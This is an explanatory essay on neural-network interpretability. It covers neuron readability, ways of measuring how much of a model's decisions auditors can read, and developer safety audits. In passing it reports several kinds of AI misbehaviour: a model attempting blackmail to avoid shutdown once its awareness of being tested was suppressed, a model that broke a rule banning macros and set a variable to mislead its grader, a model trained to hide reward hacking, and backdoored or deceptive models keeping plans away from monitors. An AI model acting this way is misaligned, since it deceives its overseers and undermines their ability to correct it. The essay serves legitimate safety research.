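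Many researchers nevertheless took results like this as a sign that neurons were the wrong unit. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, also from 2023, a person rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. Researchers responded mainly by turning to sparse autoencoders.

### The case that neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata, who had the initial idea for the 2023 project, now works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, he argues that the field had misread its evidence. Under the superposition hypothesis, when one neuron responds to several concepts, those concepts are unrelated, so knowing one tells you almost nothing about the others. Cammarata thinks that neurons instead grow from one concept to related ones, which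 he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which contains neither string.

His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A 2020 paper he co-wrote presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts, but he now thinks it detects a V shape. This interpretation also predicts the neuron's responses to other images. It fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

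He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. The original had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but in the retrained version, which had the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and in the smaller ones a neuron covered a broader concept, such as cars in general instead of one type of car. If superposition were the main way networks make up for too few neurons, the smaller versions should have had more neurons that mix unrelated things.

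Cammarata blames poor tools for much of the apparent disorder in language models' neurons. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things because the labelling tool used only the text before each token, while the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. Another neuron, in a frontier model, fired on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on encoded web addresses. When he translated the Bengali and decoded the addresses, he found that they also contained words with "pr".

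Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, counts neuron poles. An MLP neuron in this model multiplies two weighted sums of the residual stream, after passing one of them through a function that is close to zero for most negative inputs. The product can be positive or negative, so the neuron can push the stream along its own direction or against it, and each side is a pole. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

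He also argues that labels become easier to find as more neurons are labelled, because each label limits what connected neurons could plausibly mean. If a neuron takes most of its input from neurons for ships, icebergs and 1912, few labels other than the Titanic are plausible. He argues that larger models should help too, since they have room for neurons with narrower meanings. In 2023, however, OpenAI's method worked worse on larger models, possibly because their later layers were harder to explain.

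Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. His employer, Goodfire, also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks. This doesn't make the estimate wrong, but it is a good reason for people outside Goodfire to repeat the audit.

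### From 1.7% to 70%

Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and, as Hindustan Times reports, now reckons that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. Sampling error is small. The standard error of a share of 0.7 in a sample of 500 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.020$$

so a 95% confidence interval runs about four points either way, from 66% to 74%. If only 1.7% of neurons qualified, the sample would contain eight or nine of them instead of about 350. Chance cannot explain that difference.

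But the two figures answer different questions. In 2023, a neuron counted if a written label predicted more than half of the variance in its activations. In 2026, it counted if someone judged it to have one main meaning. The "postcodes" neuron would fail the 2023 test, with 20% of the variance, and could easily pass the newer one. Better labelling tools must account for some of the gain, since OpenAI had already shown that better label writers raise scores. To learn how much, researchers could write new labels for the same 500 neurons and score them by the 2023 method. If 30% passed, better labels would explain 28 of the 68 points and the looser criterion the other 40. (The 30% is invented.)

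The 90% figure also depends on the unit counted. A neuron that fires positively on French recipes and negatively on tax law would be one mixed unit in a count of neurons, but two clean units, each with one job, in a count of positive and negative poles. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles are clean in 81% of neurons, and even those neurons may have two unrelated jobs, one for each pole.

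Cammarata acknowledges that the score can vary a lot with how much weight the auditor gives to weak activations, with the layer, and with what the auditor counts as one thing. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations, though he notes that the samples were small. He does not think a single score is very important and included one because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

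Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron. The remaining 2% to 4% is still between 65,000 and 130,000 poles that nobody yet understands.

### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

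The history of the "iy" neuron explains why it responds to both a pair of letters and a phrase. If most neurons are like it, superposition is a poor explanation of how networks organise themselves. But an auditor who sees the neuron fire during a decision needs to know whether the letters or the phrase triggered it, and they can't learn that from the shared history. Nanda's objection therefore weakens the 90% as a measure of how much an auditor can read, even if Cammarata is right about how neurons come to respond to several things.

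A labeller may also find connections that the model does not use. In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, the policy writer Dean Ball imagines a neuron that fires on red sports cars, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and notes that Italy makes all of them. He uses the example to show how a seemingly random mixture can have a single meaning within the model. But a person or language model with enough general knowledge can find something in common among almost any five objects. One control would be to mix inputs that activate unrelated neurons, give the mixtures to the same labeller, and count how often it finds a single meaning. Another good check is to test whether a label predicts how the neuron responds to new inputs.

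Others reacted more strongly, both for and against the essay. An anonymous OpenAI employee thought it might come to be seen as "a major moment in scientific history". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, responded with a sceptical parable. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* quotes Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University in South Africa, who points out that the findings have not been peer reviewed. It also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the InceptionV1 neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

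### The companion paper

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion Goodfire published on 10 November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that runs only part of its MLP weights on each token. They examined what a neuron does rather than what it means. For a neuron's important firings, they traced which earlier parts of the network drove it and which later parts used its output, then grouped firings with similar traces into modes. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

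The majority of neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for the overwhelming part of their causal effect. "The majority" is a weaker claim than 90%, and according to the paper some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Comparing traces is a better criterion than judging whether two texts seem related, because it depends on the model's own connections, although the researchers still have to decide how similar two traces must be.

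Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when they fire strongly, above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every run, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's decision to give strong activations more weight. The rise is small as a percentage, but with the invented scaling exponent from the GPT-4 example, it is equivalent to giving up about 44% of the training compute. That is still much less than the 90% given up when a sparse autoencoder replaced GPT-4's activations at a single layer.

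AI agents wrote the labels after running experiments on each neuron. Given a neuron's label, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. After a neuron was removed, simulating its strong activations from the label undid 73% of the damage that a simulation could have undone. The agents also wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a label that is merely plausible.

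The 95% is less useful to an auditor than it looks, because the neuron will be inactive on most real passages. Suppose one passage in 1,000 makes a neuron fire strongly, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether the neuron fires strongly or not. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge will flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires strongly, along with 4,995 of the others, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be correct. The 73% is more informative because it comes from putting the label's predictions back into the model, which gives more weight to errors that affect the model's output.

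### What a neuron writes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone, a fellow in a research programme at Anthropic, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic studied what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so its output can have a stable meaning even if its inputs vary. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

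In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron helps the model complete both a statement about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and a statement about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but its output has the single function of adding "John". An existing automated label describes only when the neuron fires and does not mention John.

This is independent support for part of Cammarata's view, from people at a competing company. But the 1% measures how often a neuron adds two concepts at the same moment, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the share of neurons with one meaning. A neuron could add "John" at one moment and, with the opposite sign, something else at another, and never count toward the 1%.

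Counts of readable neurons are only indirect evidence about the superposition hypothesis, because neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. A cleaner test requires a model whose units researchers already understand. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) builds one by allowing only a few MLP neurons to be active at a time. Its main model scores 0.866 on automated labelling, and its experiments trace how neurons become polysemantic when researchers compress the model. Cammarata also expects neurons to become broader when space is short, so it would be useful to check whether the concepts that come to share a neuron in such a model are related.

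### Labels that are too coarse

Labels have tended to be too broad from the beginning. The contributions list of the 2023 paper credits co-author Leo Gao with first noticing this. Labels for sparse autoencoder features have the same problem. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature labelled "God" might, on closer inspection, be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

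One cause is that the labelling model usually sees the passages where a unit fires most strongly, which show little about where it stops firing. To learn that a neuron responds only to postcodes in poor areas, the labeller needs examples of postcodes on which it does not fire. The labeller also needs to explain how strongly the neuron fires. A label such as "mentions of money" doesn't explain why a neuron would fire at 2 on "wages" and at 9 on "bankruptcy", and that difference might decide whether a later neuron passes its threshold.

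Some neurons are difficult to describe in one phrase. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuronScope* that methods that write a label in a single pass struggle with neurons that respond to several distinct concepts, and they propose using a group of AI agents instead. Other neurons have no topic to name. For example, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work on neurons that regulate how confident the model's prediction is, and these may fire on texts with no subject in common. A longer label can help, but each added condition gives a reader more to check, and a label that listed every activation would predict the activations perfectly without explaining them.

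Labels can still be good enough for practical work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they write, without training anything. These neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adjusting the neurons steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Apparently a rough label is enough to find a neuron worth adjusting, but reliable detection depends more on exactly what the neuron responds to.

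### A complete list of parts

Even perfect labels for every unit would not explain how the units work together. According to *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, many researchers assume that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

Suppose an auditor has correctly labelled three neurons in the loan assistant as "poor postcode", "low income" and "refuse". Let $p$ and $i$ be 1 when the first two are active and 0 otherwise. The refusal neuron might compute either of these:

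$$r = \text{ReLU}(p + i - 1) \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = \text{ReLU}(p + i)$$

With the left-hand formula, the assistant refuses only applicants who have a low income and live in a poor area. With the right-hand formula, it also refuses people with good incomes because they live in a poor area. The three labels are the same and accurate in both cases. Only the weights between the neurons, or an experiment that changes one input at a time, can show which rule the model follows.

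OpenAI acknowledged this limit in 2023. A neuron that fires on full stops might tell the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and a label based on the text that activates it would fit both. Tigges and colleagues go further by tracing what each neuron's output does, but they do it one neuron at a time. Qwen3-32B's 3.3 million poles form more than 5 trillion pairs. Most of those pairs probably never interact in a way that matters, but an auditor doesn't know in advance which ones do. Nanda jokingly gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with one for socks, is part of a plan to take over the world, which neither label would reveal.

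Cammarata would presumably reply that the connections are part of the map, and that each labelled neuron makes the next connection easier to read. That is plausible for a neuron whose inputs all have precise labels, but coarse labels narrow down the meaning of neighbouring neurons less, and a wrong label misleads everyone who relies on it. If a path runs through five poles and each independently has a 90% chance of having one main job, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

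Knowledge is often spread over many neurons as well. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. An auditor could therefore correctly label the three neurons that contribute most to an answer, then remove them and find that the model still gives the same answer.

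## Estimating how much decision-relevant computation stays unread

These checks give an auditor several percentages, but none of them measures how often the model's decision depends on something nobody can read, which is the first thing a bank or regulator would ask. No developer appears to have published that figure for a frontier model. An auditor would have to estimate it directly, because it can't be calculated from the published percentages.

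### Why the percentages don't multiply

Multiplying the four figures below gives about 5%, but the product doesn't measure anything, because the figures describe different quantities and don't all come from the same model. SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer. The replacement model for 18L matched the original on 50% of prompts, and one graph of 18L had a replacement score of 0.61. Graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

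Multiplying shares works only when each is a share of what the previous one selected. If 60% of loan applications are complete and the bank approves half of the complete ones, then 30% of all applications are both complete and approved. Here, the 65% is a share of squared distance in one model, the 50% a share of filtered prompts in another, the 0.61 a share of the influence on a single token, and the quarter a share of prompts in a third model. Multiplying them would also count the same error several times, because a poor reconstruction lowers the match rate, the replacement score and the chance of insight.

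The researcher Stefan Heimersheim, posting as StefanHex, warned that people compute explained variance with different denominators. Some code divides each token's error by that token's own squared distance from the mean and then averages the ratios. He prefers to divide by the variance of the whole dataset. Suppose one token has a squared distance of 10,000 from the mean and an error of 10, and another has a squared distance of 100 and an error of 40. The average of the two ratios is about 20%, but the total error divided by the total squared distance is 0.5%.

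### Small directions that decide and large ones that don't

Variance explained can't stand in for the missing figure either, because it doesn't depend on how the rest of the model uses the activation. Suppose the activation at the colon of the loan prompt varies from one application to the next along many independent directions at right angles. Direction $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$, and a shift of one unit along it changes the gap between the logits of "refuse" and "approve" by $g_i$. If the later layers respond linearly and the SAE misses the set of directions $U$, then

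$$\text{variance missed} = \frac{\sum_{i \in U} \lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}, \qquad \text{decision missed} = \frac{\sum_{i \in U} g_i^2 \lambda_i}{\sum_i g_i^2 \lambda_i}$$

The second fraction is the share of variation in the logit gap that the SAE misses. Ordinary SAE training is designed to reduce only the first fraction.

Suppose the variances add up to 1,000, and the SAE reconstructs everything except one direction with a variance of 1. The value along that direction is +1 for the half of applicants who once missed a payment and −1 for the rest. Its $g$ is 3. No other direction affects the gap, which also includes a constant term of 0.5 towards "refuse". For applicants who missed a payment, the gap is 3.5, so the probability of "refuse" is 97%. For the others, the gap is −2.5 and the probability is 8%.

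The SAE explains 99.9% of the variance, but its reconstruction sets the missing direction to its average, zero, for every applicant. The gap is then 0.5 and the probability of "refuse" is 62% for everyone, so the reconstruction loses all of the variation in the decision. If the assistant picks the more likely word, it now refuses every applicant and gets half of its decisions wrong.

Such a small share is plausible. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, where Delisle and Tan found one dominant direction, all the other directions together account for only about 0.11% of the variance, so a direction that determined a loan decision there could easily account for much less than 0.1%.

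An SAE can also leave much of the variance unexplained and still capture everything that matters to the loan decision. Suppose that it misses 35% of the variance, the most that Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs could have missed, and that the missing part records the layout of the form and the style of the letter that will follow. If $g$ is zero for all of the missing part and the SAE has learned the missed-payment direction, every applicant keeps a gap of 3.5 or −2.5 and no decision changes.

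The same SAE might fail on another question, such as whether the letter mentions the right to appeal, because that could depend on the missing 35%. A coverage figure therefore applies only to a particular tool and set of decisions.

### A definition that an auditor can test

A step in the computation is decision-relevant if changing it would change what the model does in the case at hand. To turn this into a measurement, the auditor splits each activation into a part people can read, $r$, and an unread remainder, $u$:

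$$h = r + u$$

The read part, $r$, contains the features whose labels have passed a test, and the remainder, $u$, contains the other features and everything the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Decision-relevant coverage is the share of decisions in a stated set for which changing $r$ changes the outcome and changing $u$ does not.

The auditor first chooses the set, for example every application the assistant handled in one month, and defines a change of outcome, here a switch between "approve" and "refuse". The auditor then draws applications at random, without favouring those that look interesting or make good graphs.

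For each application, the auditor removes the read part and the unread part in turn and records which removal changes the outcome. The simplest way to remove a part is to replace it with its average over many applications, but this can miss a cause. In the example above, the missing direction decides every case. For applicants who never missed a payment, replacing it with its average moves the gap from −2.5 to 0.5, which changes the decision to "refuse". For those who did miss one, the gap moves from 3.5 to 0.5, and the decision is still "refuse". The auditor would therefore find the cause in only half the cases.

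A better method takes the replacement from a second application, the donor, that has the same format and the opposite decision. The auditor copies the donor's $r$ into the first application at every token of one layer and keeps the original $u$, then does the reverse. The residual streams of all tokens at one layer contain everything that the later layers will use, so copying both parts would always produce the donor's decision. Copying one part at a time has four possible results:

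| With the donor's read part | With the donor's unread part | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| decision changes | decision stays | the read part decides |
| decision stays | decision changes | the unread part decides |
| decision changes | decision changes | the original decision needs both parts |
| decision stays | decision stays | either part can hold the decision alone |

Only the first row counts as covered. The last row does not, even though swapping the unread part had no effect, because the unread part kept the decision in place when the read part changed. An explanation based on the readable features therefore leaves out something that was enough to produce the refusal.

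A large change in almost any direction can flip a borderline decision, so the auditor should also add random changes of the same size and check that they flip far fewer decisions. The auditor should also repeat the test at several layers, because at a late layer the readable part might contain a clear "high risk" feature that decides the case, while the earlier step that turned a postcode into "high risk" remains unread.

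The result also depends on what the auditor accepts as readable. If the auditor accepts "postcodes" as the label for a feature that responds only to postcodes in poor areas, the feature goes into $r$ and the result overstates coverage. A stricter test would recompute each feature's strength from its label alone and use those values in $r$.

### What 300 draws can establish

Suppose the auditor tests 300 applications, and 240 of them fall into the first row of the table. The estimated coverage is 80%, and the unread part plays a role in about 20% of decisions (95% confidence interval roughly 16% to 25%).

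If all 300 fall into the first row, the rate of unread causes could still be above zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 draws are all clean, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean draws. Once the labels exist, the extra draws need computing time but no human reading, so large samples are more practical here than with attribution graphs.

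That calculation assumes the test never misses an unread cause. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound rises from 0.99% to about 1.24%. The auditor can estimate the catch rate by hiding a known cause. For instance, they can move the feature for missed payments from $r$ to $u$, as if nobody had learned to read it, and see how often the test detects it. This estimates the catch rate only for causes like those the auditor already knows.

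The bound also applies only to cases like those sampled. If one request in 10,000 is disguised, a sample of 300 has a 97% chance of containing none. Tools may do worst on these requests, as with the disguised request for malicious code. An auditor could also sample traffic that safety filters had flagged and report those results separately. Suppose flagged requests make up 0.1% of traffic and 60 of 300 sampled have an unread cause, while the ordinary sample has none. The upper bound for all traffic is still about 1%, even though the estimated rate among flagged requests is 20%.

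A separate sample helps only with disguises somebody has already seen, because a random sample of past requests doesn't fairly represent future attacks.

### The part a model is ready to put into words

A July 2026 paper from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, comes closest to this kind of test for a recent commercial model. Its researchers looked for the part of an activation that the model could report in words, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer $\ell$ they computed a matrix

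$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

which gives the average effect of a small change in the residual stream at token $t$ on the final layer's stream at that token and later ones, $t'$. They averaged over a thousand passages, so that $J_\ell$ captures what the model tends to say because of an activation, whatever the context. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that converts the final stream into logits gives one direction per vocabulary token. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. The J-space is the set of activations that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can build when added together with positive strengths.

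The J-space part accounted for at most 10% of the variance of the activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain, but it had most of the effect on what the model reported. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers split each concept's representation into its J-space part, which accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. They swapped one part at a time for that of another concept, scaling every change to the same size. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

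The researchers then tested silent reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 90 such questions, they built a representation of the unspoken step without using the lens and split it into a J-space part, which held roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder.

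Some of that 28% came from the model rebuilding the concept inside the J-space at later layers. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed, the figure dropped to 6% (5 of the 90 questions), which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

In this measurement, a large part of the variance had little effect on an answer. This may be because, in the middle layers, the next MLP amplified the lens directions roughly ten times as strongly as random directions. The $g_i$ in the formula above stands for this kind of difference.

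But the experiments don't measure how much of the model's decision-making the J-space covers. The researchers chose questions that need an unspoken step and swapped concepts they could already name. In 39% of cases, swapping the J-space part didn't produce the expected answer. The lens may have missed part of the concept, or the model may have reached its answer another way.

Other tasks barely used the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token in a middle band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Scores on multiple-choice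 questions and sentiment classification barely changed, but with the widest band, accuracy on the questions with an unspoken step fell to near zero. How much of a decision an auditor could read from the J-space alone therefore depends on the kind of decision, and ranges from most of it to almost none.

The most relevant result for safety comes from a simulated office in which the model can avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an executive. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens while Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for a list of words related to being tested, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). In most of the altered runs it still declined, for ethical reasons. So the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test, and anyone who looked only at the unaltered model's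 outputs would have seen no blackmail attempts.

The researchers don't claim that reading the J-space is enough to monitor a model. The lens has one direction per token, so it can miss a concept that has no single-token name. It shows which concepts are present but not how they relate, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. A harmful behaviour that training has made automatic might also bypass the J-space, as continuing a Spanish passage does. Outside Anthropic, Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but this falls far short of an independent test of the main findings.

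### Turning activations into prose

Another method turns an activation into several paragraphs of text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close, and a separate penalty helps keep its text readable.

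The autoencoders in the paper explained 60% to 80% of the variance. These figures look similar to the published ones for SAEs but aren't directly comparable, because the researchers first scaled every activation to the same length, which changes which tokens contribute most to the variance. The figures also cover only one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. Even at face value, they mean the text misses 20% to 40% of the variance, and the text doesn't describe how the model computed the activation.

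Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' comparison of three Claude models again shows that variance explained is only loosely related to usefulness. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less variance throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained information the researchers expected to find. The researchers warn that differences between the models make this result hard to interpret. Within each model, the descriptions generally became more informative as variance explained rose, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder improved from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

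An SAE feature's strength comes from a short calculation, but a verbaliser is a full language model and can generate false claims. For example, it might describe a passage about Korean history as citing a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of such claims, and the rate stayed about the same during training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several nearby tokens. Readers can check claims about the input against the text itself, but claims about the model's internal reasoning need a causal test.

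One such test is to edit the description. Opus 4.6 completes a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The edit changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model uses, but the description could easily omit other causes, since the edit often failed to change the rhyme.

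Some information may never appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on, may be unable to describe its trigger in words even though other methods can detect it. The text also depends on which layer the autoencoder reads. In a model known to have a hidden objective, text from an autoencoder just before the midpoint mentioned the concept behind the objective, while text from one two thirds of the way through the model mentioned only some of the resulting habits.

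Computing requirements also limit how much an auditor can read. Each description takes about 500 tokens to generate, and the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The reinforcement learning stage for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

### What developers' audits cover

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, have begun to include readings of this kind. The published examples from Anthropic's 2026 audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview are mostly investigations of individual transcripts. In one example from the Mythos Preview system card, the instructions prohibited macros (short programs that expand into longer code). The model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading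 a grader, but the model never mentioned this in its output.

In the Opus 4.6 audit, an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker well before it began to answer. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which only the prompts had been translated into English. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out its answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

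These findings don't need a coverage figure, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed them by other means. They use the descriptions mainly to generate hypotheses, which they then test with slower methods. A claim that a model has no hidden objective would need a coverage figure, and they don't report what share of either model's decisions or computation their readings covered.

They sampled systematically only to check whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was in a test. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if any token's description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 evaluations where the model never mentioned being in a test. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

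On the blackmail evaluation, however, the method flagged fewer transcripts than a reader of the responses would have. The suspicion appeared in a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, and the 50 sampled tokens often missed it. If the relevant passage makes up 1% of a response, 50 random tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. An auditor who samples decisions at random should therefore test each decision at every token, or at least at the tokens that matter most to it.

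Measuring how often a method finds a problem requires models whose problem is known in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of its reward model, the system that scores its answers in training, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents with access to the descriptions found the root cause even without the training data, and did so more often than agents without the descriptions. SAEs didn't reliably help. This is a good test of whether a method is useful, but one planted objective can't show how often the method would miss a problem that arose by accident.

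### How much coverage is enough

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He argues that developers can currently discover a jailbreak only by trying it, and that looking inside models might let them systematically block all jailbreaks. He also thinks opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes finance and safety-critical work, where a few mistakes could do great harm.

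Judging whether auditors have found "most model problems" requires another denominator, the number of problems a model has, which nobody knows. Developers could plant problems in test models and count how many the auditors find. If auditors found 18 of 20, that would meet the goal for problems like those. It would be weaker evidence about problems that arose unintentionally in training, and the two they missed could be the most dangerous.

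Neel Nanda, writing in a personal capacity in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), doubts that current research approaches will produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. He sees interpretability as one of several layers of defence, still worth investing in because it can make the overall defence more reliable. He also criticises holding methods that study only a model's behaviour to a higher standard than interpretability, since neither is highly reliable.

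Several layers of checks are more valuable if they fail independently. If three checks each miss 20% of problems independently, only 0.8% of problems get past all three. If the same disguise defeats all three, close to 20% can still get through. Interpretability is therefore most useful for catching what behavioural tests miss, such as a model that behaves well because it suspects a test. An auditor also has to persuade others, and one reader who replied to the post doubted that anyone could convince people they had found a deceptive AI without evidence from its behaviour.

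Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has accordingly shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on tasks that stand in for specific safety goals and give measurable results, as he describes in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). He cites Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he calls himself a convert to probes, which he describes as simple, boring and effective.

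Judged by usefulness, a probe that catches disguised requests is worth having even if it reads only a tiny fraction of the activation. Usefulness is also much easier to measure than coverage. But a tool can score well on every proxy task its developers thought of and still miss the cause of a failure that none of those tasks represents.

The case for near-complete coverage rests on that gap and on Sharkey and colleagues' standard that understanding a network means being able to predict its behaviour even on arbitrary inputs. To rule out a hidden behaviour, an auditor has to know that nothing in the unread part could produce it. The loan example shows how small that part can be, and a deceptive model might have a reason to keep its plans there. Even with a bound of 1%, if an assistant makes a million decisions a day, 10,000 of them could have a cause that nobody has read. Lowering the bound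 to one in a million would take about 3 million clean draws and would still not cover disguised requests that the sample lacked.

Near-complete coverage may not require explaining nearly all of the variance, since much of it may have no effect on the decision. An auditor could focus on a few dangerous actions, such as transferring money or switching off a log, and try to account for everything that could trigger them. That is a much smaller task than reading the whole model, but it is still hard because the triggers include untried inputs, and swapping activations between known cases can't reveal what those inputs would do.
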